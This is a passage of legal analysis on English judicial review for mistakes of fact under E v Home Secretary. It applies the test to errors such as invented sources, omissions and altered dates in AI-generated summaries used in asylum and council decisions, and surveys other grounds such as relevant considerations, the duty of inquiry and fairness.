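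He then went through the record, which included a prime minister's statement to Parliament in 2009, the National Security Strategy of 2010 and a partnership agreement with Afghanistan from 2012. The record overwhelmingly supported one conclusion, and the ministry's lawyers had replied with an assertion but no evidence. On this approach, a fact can be established even if the public body disputes it in court, provided the body has no evidence for its position.

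That is a generous reading of "uncontentious", and it has not been fully tested. At the hearing, Saini asked the ministry's barrister whether it really meant to maintain its position, and two days later the ministry withdrew the refusal. Saini gave judgment anyway and said he would have quashed the decision. The Administrative Court Blog's *From evaluative assessment to question of fact* (2026) emphasises that Saini treated what the ministry called an evaluation as a fact open to review. Garnham's contrary remark was not essential to his own decision, so a future court could follow either judge.

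### A claimant who did not cause the mistake

The woman in the compensation case met this condition because she had reasonably left it to the police to provide the medical report. A claimant usually cannot complain if the official relied on a wrong date the claimant gave on a form, or did not see a crucial letter because the claimant's solicitor left it out. Carnwath thought the failures of a party's advisers were generally no excuse, though this rule can be hard on someone who had no way to check a lawyer's work.

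Judges do not always apply the condition strictly. In Haile, which Carnwath treated as an example of the ground, an adjudicator was wrong about which Ethiopian political party the claimant was connected with. The Court of Appeal corrected the mistake even though the claimant's advisers should have noticed it and did not. Carnwath put this down to the unusual facts of the case.

Kanhirakandan is harder to reconcile with the condition. The Home Secretary relied on the mistake, but her own department had failed to produce the evidence. Whipple accepted that the Home Secretary bore the primary responsibility, but treated the condition as met "to some degree" because the man knew all about the earlier judicial review and had written a witness statement that avoided mentioning it. On Carnwath's wording, the question should have been whether the Home Secretary was responsible, and she plainly was.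 Whipple was using Carnwath's conditions as a checklist for deciding whether the result was unfair overall, which is consistent with his remark that they were not a precise code. This approach makes the outcome of a borderline case difficult to predict.

### A material part in the reasoning

Halliday could show from the Parole Board's own words that the mistakes were material. The panel mentioned both in the paragraph listing the matters to which it gave "particular weight". When he asked the board to reconsider, it decided that the factual error had not played a material part. Judge Charman found that conclusion unreasonable because the first panel's reasons contradicted it. He quashed the second decision as well and ordered a new hearing.

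In CHD the mistake affected an earlier step in the reasoning. The official first looked at the organisation and concluded that anyone who worked on the project was "unlikely" to have contributed much to national security, and only then considered what CHD himself had done. Saini said that this had counted against CHD from the start, and that nobody could be sure how the application would have turned out otherwise.

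Some mistakes are too minor to count. In a 1996 television licensing case, Lord Justice Henry distinguished a misunderstanding about the foundation of a decision from one that was not grave enough to undermine a decision resting on many factors. The barrister Michael Kent, who had argued the losing side of the compensation case, proposed that a mistake should count only if the decision turned on it. Carnwath chose a lower threshold, so a claimant does not have to prove that she would have won without the mistake. However, a separate rule normally requires the court to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same.

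### New evidence

Some mistakes are visible in papers the decision-maker had. In Simplex, the mistake could be seen by comparing the council's study with what the minister wrote about it. But a claimant who needs a document the decision-maker never saw must persuade the court to admit it. Judges are reluctant to do so because they are reviewing the decision rather than remaking it.

Under the traditional rule from Powis (1981), a court will accept new evidence to show what material the decision-maker had, to decide a fact on which their power depended, to show whether they followed an essential procedure, or to prove misconduct such as bias or fraud. In E, Carnwath rejected the Home Office's argument that this list was complete, and the High Court has since confirmed that it is not. Lang records that, in a case brought by the Law Society, the High Court extended the list to expert evidence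 that exposes a serious technical error in the decision-maker's reasoning.

Carnwath started from Ladd v Marshall (1954), a case about ordinary civil appeals, in deciding when to admit new evidence of a mistake of fact. A party must show that they could not have obtained the evidence with reasonable diligence in time for the original hearing, that it would probably have had an important influence on the result, and that it is apparently credible. The court can relax these requirements in exceptional circumstances if the interests of justice demand it.

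The diligence requirement overlaps with the condition that the claimant did not cause the mistake. A claimant who could have produced a document but did not will struggle to meet either. But Carnwath did not think diligence required an asylum seeker's lawyers to search for new country reports every week while the tribunal was preparing its decision, because lawyers do most of their work around hearings and appeals.

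Kanhirakandan is an example of exceptional circumstances. The Home Office had had the accountant's evidence all along, so it failed the diligence requirement. The Upper Tribunal still admitted the evidence, and the Court of Appeal held that it was entitled to. The man's case was going back for a new hearing anyway, so admitting the evidence would not reopen a dispute that everyone thought was over. He already knew what was in the evidence, and it was now central to his appeal. Whipple also saw a public interest in not granting people permission to stay based on false or incomplete information.

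### Facts that the court decides for itself

A claimant does not have to meet the conditions in E if the mistake concerns a precedent fact, meaning a fact on which the public body's power depends. The court then decides for itself whether that fact exists, even if the parties dispute it.

The leading case is Khawaja (1983), which concerned immigration officers' power to detain and remove illegal entrants. In 1980 the House of Lords had held that a court could ask only whether an officer had reasonable grounds for believing that someone had entered illegally. In Khawaja it abandoned that view, because Parliament had given officers power only over people who were in fact illegal entrants, and because a person's liberty was at stake. The Home Office now had to prove to the court, on the balance of probabilities, that the person was an illegal entrant. It succeeded against Mr Khawaja, who had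 deceived the officers about his marriage, but failed against a second man, Mr Khera, because it could not prove that he had deceived anyone.

In A v Croydon (2009) the Supreme Court applied the idea to councils' duty to provide accommodation for certain children in need. Two young asylum seekers said that they were under 18, but social workers had assessed them as adults. The councils argued that the court should ask only whether the assessments were reasonable. Lady Hale reasoned that the council should decide whether someone is "in need", because that calls for professional judgment. But whether someone is a "child" has a right or wrong answer, however difficult to find, so the court must decide it.

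The court decides these facts itself because an official's mistake must not change the official's powers. If a reasonable but wrong belief were enough, an officer could lawfully detain a person whom Parliament had never authorised anyone to detain, and a council could avoid its duty to a 16-year-old by believing he was 19.

This is much better for the claimant, but it takes up far more of the court's time. Judges may have to hear witnesses and experts, and the Administrative Court now routinely transfers age disputes to the Upper Tribunal. Few facts qualify, because most statutes leave the facts of individual cases to the official, and a claimant must show from the words of the statute that Parliament made the power or duty depend on the fact itself. Saini's approach in CHD resembles precedent fact in that he decided what the government's objectives had been, but he still asked whether the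 mistake was material, as the E test requires.

### The dispute over the ground

Academic lawyers have argued about E since it appeared, partly over whether unfairness is the right basis for the test. Paul Craig examined the case in *Judicial Review, Appeal and Factual Error* (2004), and Christopher Forsyth and Emma Dring did so in *The Final Frontier* (2010). Fairness in public law normally concerns procedure. A tribunal that hears both sides, reads every document and then gets a date wrong has followed a fair procedure, so calling its decision unfair may just mean that it is wrong. Carnwath answered that courts had already taken fairness this far in a 1976 case about price controls on a television company.

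The main alternative is to treat the mistake as a breach of the limits on the official's power, on the theory that Parliament expects officials to act on true facts. Wade and Forsyth's textbook suggested that review for factual mistakes would be a new branch of the rule against exceeding one's powers, and the House of Lords quoted that passage in the compensation case.

The choice affects who can win. If the concern is that officials should act on true facts, it should not matter who caused the mistake, even if it was the claimant's solicitor. The condition about responsibility makes sense only if the concern is fairness to the claimant, which favours Carnwath's explanation of his own test. Kanhirakandan supports the other explanation, since it is strained to say that a government department was treated unfairly because it forgot its own evidence. Whipple relied more on the public interest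 in a correct result, and on the "windfall" that the man would otherwise have received.

Ryu (2024), in *Is the Error of Fact Doctrine Based on a Mistake?*, rejects the ground more completely. He argues that Carnwath's remarks about it were not necessary to the decision and so do not bind later courts. The outcome of E gives him some support. The Court of Appeal allowed both appeals because the tribunal had failed to consider ordering a rehearing, and expressly left open whether the new evidence showed an error of law. But the Court of Appeal has since relied on the ground to decide Kanhirakandan, so a High Court judge is unlikely to discard it. Ryu also argues that nobody can apply the test in a principled way. The flexible treatment of responsibility in Kanhirakandan is good evidence for this, though Halliday's case shows that the test can also work without difficulty.

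Other writers doubt whether the distinction between fact and law can be relied on so heavily. Rebecca Williams, in *When is an error not an error?* (2007), proposed dividing challenges to an official's view of their own powers into three categories, including true jurisdictional error. Paul Daly's *Facticity* (2021) treats the subject as a question of who decides, since calling an issue "fact" is one way of leaving it to the official. McCue (2021) is more cynical, and describes law and fact as labels that judges attach afterwards to show that they wanted to intervene.

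A second 2026 parole case makes McCue's view somewhat plausible. One Pump Court's *High Court quashes unlawful no-release decision by the Parole Board* describes how a panel twice wrote that a prisoner's licence would end automatically after two years, which was impossible because he was serving a life sentence. A lawyer could call that a mistake of fact about the prisoner or a mistake of law about licences. McCue's criticism is less persuasive for facts such as whether Halliday had offended on licence, which nobody would call a question of law.

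The most practical objection is that the ground lets people who have lost on the facts bring what is really another appeal on the facts. Gatehouse Chambers' *Challenging an error of fact* points out that the Administrative Court has no fact-finders, and warns judges not to read E broadly. The barrister for the man in Kanhirakandan argued that if ignorance of evidence counts as a mistake of fact, anyone who produces a document late can say the tribunal made a mistake by not knowing about it. The rules on diligence and responsibility normally prevent this, but the Court of Appeal accepted a relaxed version of both in that case.

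Supporters can reply that the court does not take over the decision, since a successful claimant usually gets only a new one. An uncorrected mistake can also do extreme harm. Administrative Law Matters' *Administrative Law Values V* (2014) observes that many of the modern cases concern asylum seekers, for whom errors are exceptionally serious. Finally, where the fact is established, a judge does not need to weigh evidence, because a record will settle the matter. This last reply is the strongest, but it depends on keeping the second condition strict. Halliday needed only his records, whereas people in a dispute like the one in Shaheen need a tribunal that can hear the husband and the wife.

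## Applying the test to errors made by AI tools

In July 2026 the Upper Tribunal considered an asylum refusal that relied on a document nobody could find. The claimant had fled Morocco with her child. She said that she had been forced into marriage as a child, raped and abused at home for years, and that her husband was a powerful criminal who she feared would kill her if she went back. The missing document was a country policy note of July 2021, which the Home Office had cited in its refusal letter as evidence that Morocco protected women in her position well enough for her to return.

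The Law Platform, a legal news site citing the Guardian, reports that neither public records nor the Home Office's own country policy team could confirm that the note existed. The judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN [Country Policy and Information Note] has ever existed". *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026) also reports that the note had probably never existed.

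The judge thought the references to the note "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", but he did not find that an AI tool had invented it. He said that if one had, this would be "an extremely serious failing" by the Home Office. An official could have made the same error by misremembering a title or copying a bad reference from an older letter. A Home Office spokesperson did not directly address the point about AI, but said that the department assesses every application individually on the latest available evidence.

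The judge could criticise the refusal without knowing where the note came from. He regarded relying on a document that never existed as a serious procedural irregularity, and compared it to relying on "bogus evidence". The harm to the claimant is the same whether a forger, a careless official or a language model invented the document.

The Home Office first directed inquiries about the reference to an archive that did not contain the cited note. It then produced an unpublished internal document, called a Country Information Note, that it had not disclosed during the proceedings. The Country Information Note contained no general finding that women at risk of a forced marriage or abuse at home would be safe in Morocco. It recorded that child marriage was widespread and that Moroccan law did not explicitly make marital rape a crime. So even if the official had meant to cite this document and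 misnamed it, the refusal letter would still have misdescribed the evidence.

This was a statutory appeal, not a judicial review. It was still under way in late July, and the woman had not won asylum. Without the note, the Home Office loses a reason for refusing her, but she must still show that she is at risk.

As reported, the judge treated the problem as one of procedure. The facts also fit the four conditions in E v Home Secretary, which apply to the official's mistake, not the tool's. If a tool invents a document and the official notices and disregards the document, the court has no mistake to correct. If the official believes the document is real, the claimant has to prove that it does not exist, but not that software invented it.

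### A fabricated source

The Moroccan woman and Mrs Shah, the hypothetical applicant for a parking badge, would both meet the first condition. The official in the Moroccan woman's case believed that a policy note existed, and the official in Mrs Shah's case believed that a walking assessment existed. Neither document existed when the officials made their decisions.

The second condition is that the fact is established, so the claimant's choice of fact matters. To meet the test, each woman has to prove only that the document does not exist. Neither has to prove whether Morocco can protect a woman from her husband or how far Mrs Shah can walk on a bad day, which are both contentious. The Court of Appeal drew the same distinction in Kanhirakandan.

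It is easiest to prove that something does not exist when there is a complete list that would include it. The Home Office publishes its country policy notes, and a council can ask the therapist's employer for a record of appointments. A reference to "reports from local charities" would be much harder to disprove, because nobody can search every charity's files. A claimant could ask the department to produce the reports and rely on its failure to do so. Saini's judgment in CHD would help her, since he did not treat a fact as contentious merely because the ministry disputed it without evidence.

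Neither claimant caused the mistake. Materiality is also easy to show for the Moroccan woman, because the official cited the note in her refusal letter as a reason. It is harder for Mrs Shah because her refusal letter does not mention the invented assessment, so she needs the summary to show that the assessment played a part. Once she has the summary, she should succeed, because an apparently independent professional's observation of a 400-metre walk would be the most damaging evidence in the file.

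### An omitted detention

Most people who are refused asylum by the Home Office can appeal to a tribunal that looks at the evidence afresh, so the next three examples concern an invented claimant, Mr Idris, who has no such appeal. He told his interviewer that the police had held him for nine days in 2022 after a demonstration. The AI summary mentions the demonstration but leaves out the detention. Alsherif and Deen warn that both Home Office tools can filter out relevant facts in this way.

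Leaving something out of a summary can amount to a mistake of fact, even if every sentence in the summary is true, because the test concerns what the official believed and an omission can cause a false belief. Suppose the official writes in the refusal letter that Mr Idris "has never claimed to have come to the attention of the authorities". That is a false statement about what he said, and the transcript disproves it. Scarman's wording in Tameside also helps Mr Idris, because it covered ignorance of a fact as well as misunderstanding.

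Now suppose the official refuses the claim because Mr Idris was not a prominent activist, and does not mention the detention at all. The official may not have known about the detention, or may have read about it and thought it unimportant, which would be a judgment about weight that is the official's to make. Silence is not strong evidence of ignorance. In MA (Somalia) (2010), the Supreme Court said that courts should be slow to infer that a tribunal ignored a point merely because it did not mention it. That guidance protects specialist judges, and a caseworker given a faulty summary may deserve less benefit of the doubt, but Mr Idris would still need some evidence that the official did not know about the detention.

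The summary could be that evidence. If it omits the detention, and the official's reasons follow it point by point, a judge could reasonably infer that the official worked from the summary. Without the summary, Mr Idris's only evidence is that the letter does not mention the detention.

He would meet the other conditions if he could prove the mistaken belief. He mentioned the detention when asked, so he did not cause the omission. The detention was also important, because the Immigration Rules treat past persecution as a serious indication that a person's fear is well founded. He should win if the official wrote that he had never claimed to have attracted attention. If the letter does not address this, he will probably lose on this ground unless the summary or some other document shows what the official believed. He would do better to argue on a different ground, that the official failed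 to consider something relevant.

Government lawyers would object that if ignorance of evidence already in the file counts as a mistake of fact, any claimant could complain that an official overlooked a single page. The barrister in Kanhirakandan made a similar objection about evidence that a party produces late. The government's objection has some force when the official overlooked a detail, but much less when the official made a definite statement about the file that anyone can see is wrong.

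### A changed date

In this version the summary includes the detention but puts it in 2020. Mr Idris had given the right year, 2022, both in the interview and in an earlier written statement. The official compares the summary with the statement, finds two different years and concludes that Mr Idris is making up his story.

The claimant has a good case. The official was mistaken about an existing fact, because the transcript establishes what the claimant said in the interview. The official may dispute whether the police ever detained him, but cannot sensibly dispute which year he gave. A judge can compare the two documents without deciding whether to believe him.

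The date would probably be material as well. For most current asylum claims, the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 requires the claimant to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that he fears persecution. The official assesses the danger only after the claimant has proved this, and applies a lower standard of proof. An apparent contradiction can therefore end a claim before anyone considers conditions in the country.

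Materiality is harder to establish if the official lists six contradictions and only one is false. Mr Idris does not have to show that the false one was decisive. He could argue that an official who thinks she has caught someone lying about his detention will be less likely to accept innocent explanations for the rest. But if the other five are serious and the official mentions the date only in passing, a court may well decide that the error played no real part in the decision.

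A benefits case decided in March also supports Mr Idris, on the ground of procedural unfairness. In *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal had done its own research, got an incorrect result and used it in deciding whether to believe the claimant, who had no chance to comment. Judge Johnston held in the Upper Tribunal that this was unfair. Software had no known part in the case, but Mr Idris is in much the same position, because someone else's error has damaged his credibility and he has had no opportunity to correct it. The tool writes its summary after the interview, so the interviewer cannot have asked him about a contradiction that first appeared in the summary.

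### A verdict that an account is "vague" or high-risk

Finally, suppose that the tool gets every fact right but calls Mr Idris's account of his detention "vague". The official repeats the word in the refusal letter and gives it as the main reason for disbelieving him. Mr Idris could easily show that the description was material, but he would fail the second condition, because whether an account is vague is a matter of judgment that cannot be settled by checking the transcript. If he remembers the colour of his cell door but not the name of the police station, one careful reader might consider his account detailed and another might disagree.

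Saini's reasoning in CHD does not help much here, because whether an account is vague has no single right answer, unlike the question of what ministers had chosen in the past.

Mr Idris's lawyer should check whether the tool gave a factual reason for calling his account vague. If it wrote "because he gave no dates", and he gave four, the official has made a checkable mistake about the interview. His case is then as strong as the one in the example of the changed date, provided the supposed lack of dates was a real part of the official's reasoning.

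The same approach works for a rating of "high-risk". A claimant cannot disprove the prediction, and the tool did give that rating. But if it did so because it had matched him with another man's criminal record, the match is a mistake about an existing fact. He would then have to show that the official relied on the match, or on a rating that the match had changed. This is difficult when the system combines hundreds of factors without showing their weights. If he cannot identify a false fact, he needs another ground of review, such as irrationality or the official's failure to make an independent decision.

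### What the transcript can and cannot prove

Comparing the summary with the original transcript can show only whether the tool misreported what the claimant said. That is enough to establish the omitted detention and the changed date, but it does not help if the transcript is wrong. If Mr Idris said 2022 and the interpreter said 2020, the tool summarised the transcript correctly and the interpreter made the error. To prove it, Mr Idris would need an audio recording of the interview, and perhaps a second interpreter to say what he meant. If the two interpreters disagreed, the fact might no longer be uncontentious.

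Ambiguous answers cause a similar problem. Suppose the transcript reads, "They took me after the protest, the second one, in the winter." A tool may turn this into a definite date that Mr Idris never gave. He can prove that he did not state the date, but he may not be able to prove that it is wrong. His better argument is the narrower one that the official wrongly believed he had given a definite date.

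A claimant also needs something to compare with the transcript. A refusal letter that repeats the false date is enough, because it shows the official's own mistake. If the letter refers only to "inconsistencies in your account", the claimant would need the summary the official read. Running the transcript through the same model again would be a poor substitute, because the new summary could contain the right year even though the original did not. Illingworth reconstructed the Home Office's unpublished instructions to the tool and ran them a hundred times to show how the summary changes from one run to the next.

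### Whether a claimant can be responsible for a summary she never saw

The third condition should rarely cause difficulty when a public body's own tool made the error, because the claimant did not choose the tool, write its instructions or see what it produced. Illingworth points out that asylum claimants are allowed to correct the record of their interview but not to see the summary. A department could hardly blame them for failing to correct a document it kept from them.

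But the right to correct the transcript can count against a claimant. If the transcript wrongly gives 2020, and neither Mr Idris nor his solicitor corrects it when they have the chance, the Home Office can argue that they share responsibility for the error the tool later repeated. That would be harsh on someone who does not read English and has no solicitor. Courts have been flexible about the condition that the claimant must not be responsible for the mistake, as in Haile, but Mr Idris could not rely on that.

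A claimant might also contribute to an error by supplying confusing evidence. Mrs Shah sent in sixty pages without an index, but the council would have only a weak argument that this contributed to the error. Poor organisation may explain why an official missed something, but not why a tool invented an assessment that appears nowhere in those pages. The council's argument would be stronger if she had accidentally included another patient's records and the tool had summarised them.

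If a refusal letter cites a fabricated source, the claimant's lawyer could have looked it up. That failure may count against the claimant, because Carnwath generally held parties to their advisers' failures. However, the condition concerns responsibility for the mistake, and a lawyer who fails to notice an invented policy note has not caused the official to rely on it. A lawyer can also reasonably assume that publications a government department cites as its own exist, much as the woman in the compensation case could reasonably rely on the police.

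A claimant who does notice the error should still report it immediately, because delay could cause problems with the time limit and with the requirement of diligence for new evidence. Reporting it also strengthens the claimant's case if the official refuses to correct the mistake, because the department cannot deny that it knew.

### When the official says the whole file was read

A public body is most likely to contest the fourth condition. In a statement to WIRED, quoted in Bot Mutiny, the Home Office said that caseworkers use the tools "only to assist in navigating interview records and policy information". An official in Mr Idris's case could say that she read the full transcript, as the rules require, and used the summary only to navigate it. If that is true, an error in the summary may not have affected her decision.

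The answer depends mainly on what she wrote at the time. If the letter contains the false date, her statement does not help much, because although she may have read the transcript, she still made her decision believing that Mr Idris had said 2020. In Halliday, the judge likewise relied on the panel's original reasons, not the Parole Board's later view of them.

If the letter does not contain the error, her statement matters much more. Mr Idris's barrister would probably have no chance to question her in court about how she read a 50-page transcript. A judge will not lightly reject a civil servant's signed statement just because it is convenient for the department. Mr Idris would need documents that contradict it, such as a computer log showing that she never opened the transcript, or a decision that copies distinctive wording from the summary.

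The Home Office's description of the tools as navigation aids also has a weakness, because a navigation aid affects what people find. If a summary omits a detention, an official who uses it to decide which parts of the transcript need close attention will have no reason to return to the pages about that detention. She may truthfully say that she read everything, even though she skimmed the passage that mattered most. This is plausible, but a judge would need evidence that it happened in the particular case, not just general research on automation bias.

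Three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, examined the Home Office's AI tools for Open Rights Group, and their opinion came out in March 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports their concern that the tools' summaries may lead to material errors of fact and overlooked evidence. No rule requires caseworkers to check a summary against its source, which makes it more plausible that an error survived but does not prove that a particular official failed to check.

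Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* says that a legal opinion by barristers opens the way to challenges by applicants who believe AI played a part in their assessments. That belief would not establish a mistake of fact, because the claimant must identify something false that the official relied on. The barristers' main conclusion was that the failure to tell applicants about the tools is probably unlawful, and an applicant could make that argument even if every summary were accurate. Courts are free to disagree with the opinion, which a campaign group published.

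### When the claimant used the tool

The result changes if the claimant's side introduced the error. In AA v Home Secretary (2026) the First-tier Tribunal considered how much weight to give a witness's letter that ChatGPT had translated. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's commentary on the decision, emphasises the need to check such documents before filing and discusses when to alert the tribunal.

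Suppose that ChatGPT had translated "neighbour" as "brother" in a letter like this one, and an official had disbelieved the claimant because he had said he had no brother. The official would have been mistaken about what the witness wrote, and the original letter would prove it. The mistake would also be material. But the claimant or his solicitor supplied the translation, so the claimant would probably fail the third condition. If the Home Office had produced the same translation with the same tool, he would probably succeed.

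This rule is defensible because the person who submits a translation is usually best placed to check it. It is less fair to a claimant who cannot read English, cannot afford a translator and uses a free tool because he would otherwise have nothing to submit. He could ask the court to relax the condition, but his case would be stronger if he had said that the translation came from ChatGPT, because the official would then have had a reason to ask for a better one before relying on a single word.

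Another tribunal reduced the risk by having the interpreter at the hearing read a translated witness statement back to the claimant. Solicitors Journal's *KS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* describes an asylum appeal in which the judge could not establish whether an interpreter or an online tool had translated the statement. The claimant could not verify the English himself. After hearing the statement read back, he made one amendment and adopted it as his evidence. He lost the appeal on credibility, but he had confirmed what his statement contained. An asylum claimant has no similar opportunity to hear and correct the Home Office's summary of his interview.

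### Fabricated legal authorities

A fabricated judgment and a fabricated policy note are both convincing references to documents that do not exist. However, a court will treat them differently, because it decides for itself what the law is.

Suppose the official who refused Mrs Shah's badge had cited an invented Court of Appeal decision that people who can walk with a stick never qualify. Her lawyer would show that the rules contain no such restriction, and the official's misreading of them would be an error of law. He would not need the four conditions in E, so it would not matter whether the point was contentious, or even whether Mrs Shah's own adviser had made the same error in her application.

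If the invented judgment had stated the law correctly, she would probably gain nothing by exposing it, because the official would still have applied the right rule. Invented evidence is seldom harmless, because the official needs evidence to support a statement of fact. The policy note in the Moroccan woman's case counts as evidence, at least as far as the Home Office cited it for conditions in Morocco. A note may also contain policy about how officials should decide claims, and inventing a policy could lead to an error of law.

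British courts have so far seen false citations mostly in documents that lawyers and litigants submit. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 incidents, up from the two or three he knew of in February 2025. Of these, 64 per cent are in a category made up mainly of people without lawyers, and 18 per cent are in one for lawyers and their firms. The rest are mixed, unclear or of some other kind. The collection includes suspected and disputed uses of AI, and Lee warns that it does not show which group makes such errors more often.

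*Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough* (2025), the best-known ruling, is a Divisional Court decision covering two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a judicial review against Haringey council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court was enforcing lawyers' duties to the court, not deciding whether a public body had made a lawful decision. False citations can therefore get a claimant's lawyer into serious trouble, but they don't establish whether the claimant was right.

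The Upper Tribunal has applied the same principles to immigration lawyers, including in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. Its claim form now requires confirmation that every authority cited exists. A lawyer challenging an asylum refusal must therefore check each case she cites, but the caseworker who wrote the refusal has no equivalent duty to check the output of the Home Office's tools.

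## Other grounds when the mistake test does not fit

Mr Idris, the invented asylum claimant, could not use mistake of fact against a tool that called his account "vague". He also could not use it if the truth were in serious dispute, or if the fault lay in the tool's design and he could not point to a false sentence. Other grounds of judicial review may then help, because they concern how the official reached the decision. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* relies on most of these grounds. It is a March 2026 opinion by the barristers Allen, Masters and Jackson on the Home Office's asylum tools.

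### Evidence that a summary left out

A public body acts unlawfully if it ignores something it had to consider. In Wednesbury (1947), Lord Greene said that officials must consider whatever the statute requires, expressly or by implication. Often the statute leaves officials to decide what else to consider. The court will then intervene only if a matter was so obviously relevant that no reasonable official would have left it out.

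A stricter rule applies to asylum decisions. The barristers' opinion for Open Rights Group quotes Lord Justice Sedley's statement in Karanakaran (2000) that asylum decision-makers must take "everything material" into account. Mr Idris told his interviewer that the police had held him for nine days, which is plainly material. If the tool left this out and the official did not take it in from the transcript either, she broke the rule. Mr Idris does not have to prove that she held a false belief, which he would have to do if he relied on a mistake of fact.

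It also matters less that the refusal letter does not mention the detention. In YH (Iraq) (2010), Carnwath said that asylum decisions must show that the decision-maker properly considered every factor that might help the claimant. A letter that discussed the demonstration but not the detention that followed it would be hard to defend under that standard. A court might not scrutinise the decision about Mrs Shah's parking badge as closely.

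A department might reply that the tool processed the whole transcript and that officials have always worked from other people's summaries. In the National Association of Health Stores case (2005), about a ban on a herbal remedy, the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister's briefing can leave out minor details. But it refused to treat the minister as knowing everything that his civil servants knew. The barristers similarly argue that it is not enough for the tool to have considered the evidence if the official has not.

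This ground only requires the official to consider the evidence. If she read about the detention and gave it little weight, Mr Idris would have to show that this was irrational.

An official can also err by considering something irrelevant. Sales warns against using a tool's output to support a decision it was not meant to support. Suppose a visa department rates applications by complexity so that experienced staff get the complicated ones. An official who treats a high rating as a sign of dishonesty has relied on an irrelevant factor, because the rating measures only complexity.

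### Whether anyone checked the tool

The duty of inquiry requires a public body to take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for a decision. It comes from Tameside, the 1976 case about comprehensive schools.

Mrs Shah could argue that the official breached the duty in her own case by opening none of the sixty pages of medical records he or she had. She could also argue that the council breached it earlier, when it chose to use the tool, if nobody had measured how often its output includes invented facts. Sales has suggested that courts could use the duty in roughly this way, to make public bodies examine the risk of bias in the systems they choose.

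The claimant's argument about her own file is much safer than an argument that the council should have tested the tool more thoroughly. In Balajigari (2019) the Court of Appeal confirmed that the public body, not the court, decides how thoroughly to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable body could have thought that it knew enough. A council that tried the tool on fifty old files and dealt with the problems it found has probably done enough, even if a statistician would have wanted five hundred. It would be easier to challenge a council that relied on the supplier's brochure, but a claimant whose own summary was accurate would still struggle to show that the lack of testing made any difference to her.

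In R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal came closest to saying what checks a new technology needs. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, objected to the police using cameras there to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The court found that the police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Nobody had proved that the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities, but the police had never tried to find out, either themselves or through an independent check.

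The police made two arguments that a department using a generative tool might also make. They said first that the manufacturer would not reveal the software's training data because it was commercially confidential. The court understood the manufacturer's position but held that it did not release the police from their own duty. The police also said that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it. The court did not think this was enough, because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

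However, Bridges concerned discrimination, and the court did not say that public bodies must measure the general accuracy of their software. A tool that was equally unreliable for everyone might not breach the equality duty. Mr Idris could rely on Bridges directly if nobody had checked whether the tool garbles interviews more often for some nationalities than for others. For ordinary inaccuracy, he could use it only by analogy, to support an argument about the duty of inquiry.

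### Findings without evidence and faulty methods

In 2017 the Lord Chancellor cut criminal defence lawyers' fees in cases with very large amounts of evidence. He relied on an official analysis of how much certain court rulings had added to the legal aid bill. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, challenged the cut with expert evidence that the analysis was unsound. In R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor (2018) the High Court agreed and quashed the decision. It held that a decision can be irrational because of flawed reasoning, even if another minister might reasonably have reached the same result. Its examples of such flaws include a lack of evidence for an important step and a serious error of logic or method.

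The example about evidence is useful because it applies to a single step. The council had some evidence about Mrs Shah's health, but none that she had walked 400 metres. She could argue this alongside mistake of fact, and the argument has no separate condition about who caused the error.

A description such as "vague" is harder to challenge, because almost any long interview contains an answer that someone could fairly call vague. Mr Idris would do better to look for a flaw in the official's logic. If she called his account vague because he could not name the police station, but he had said that the police took him there blindfolded, her reason makes no sense.

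Errors of method matter most for ratings and predictions. Suppose a tool rates visa applicants partly by how often officials have refused people of the same nationality, and those officials were following the tool's earlier ratings. The tool's past ratings would then count as independent evidence that those ratings were right. An expert could explain this error to a judge without anyone having to show that a particular applicant was honest.

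But experts are expensive, and they need access to the system. Sales expects courts will have to admit more expert evidence, sometimes let each side question the other's expert, and protect commercial secrets by restricting who may see them. Judicial review is poorly suited to this because it normally relies on written statements and has a three-month time limit. A claimant must also show that the flaw is serious, since a court will not choose between two reasonable methods.

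It is harder still to challenge a whole system on the ground that it often makes mistakes. In A v Home Secretary (2021) the Supreme Court held that a policy is not unlawful merely because it creates a risk of unfair decisions. The court asks whether officials can follow the policy lawfully, or whether it will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. A department that tells its officials to read every transcript has a good argument that its policy passes this test, even if its summaries are often bad. Sales suggests that where there are signs of a systemic problem, the court could require the public body to explain how the system works and what results it produces, since only it has that information.

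Finally, the flaw has to matter to the decision. In autumn 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Crown Prosecution Service's decision to continue prosecuting a child, even though the service's record cited a Court of Appeal case that does not exist. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* reports that the outcome, in the judges' view, did not depend on the prosecutor's explanation. The Guardian reported that an AI search summary may have supplied the reference.

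### A chance to correct the summary

Fairness usually requires a public body to let people respond to the case against them, which they cannot do without knowing what it is. In the leading case, Doody (1993), the House of Lords held that prisoners serving life sentences were entitled to know the substance of the advice the Home Secretary received about their minimum terms, and to comment on it.

This ground suits disputed facts. Suppose the summary states that Mr Idris "changed his account when challenged", and he says that he was only correcting the interpreter. A judge working from written statements could not easily settle that dispute, but on this ground the judge does not have to. Mr Idris needs to show only that the statement counted against him and that he had no chance to answer it.

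Fairness sometimes requires more than a description of a tool. In Eisai (2008), the body that advises the NHS on which treatments to fund had assessed an Alzheimer's drug with a spreadsheet model. It gave the drug company a version that the company could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that this was unfair because the company could not test the model by changing its assumptions. A court may be slower to require this much disclosure in thousands of individual asylum cases, but the ruling shows that judges will consider whether disclosure lets people respond usefully.

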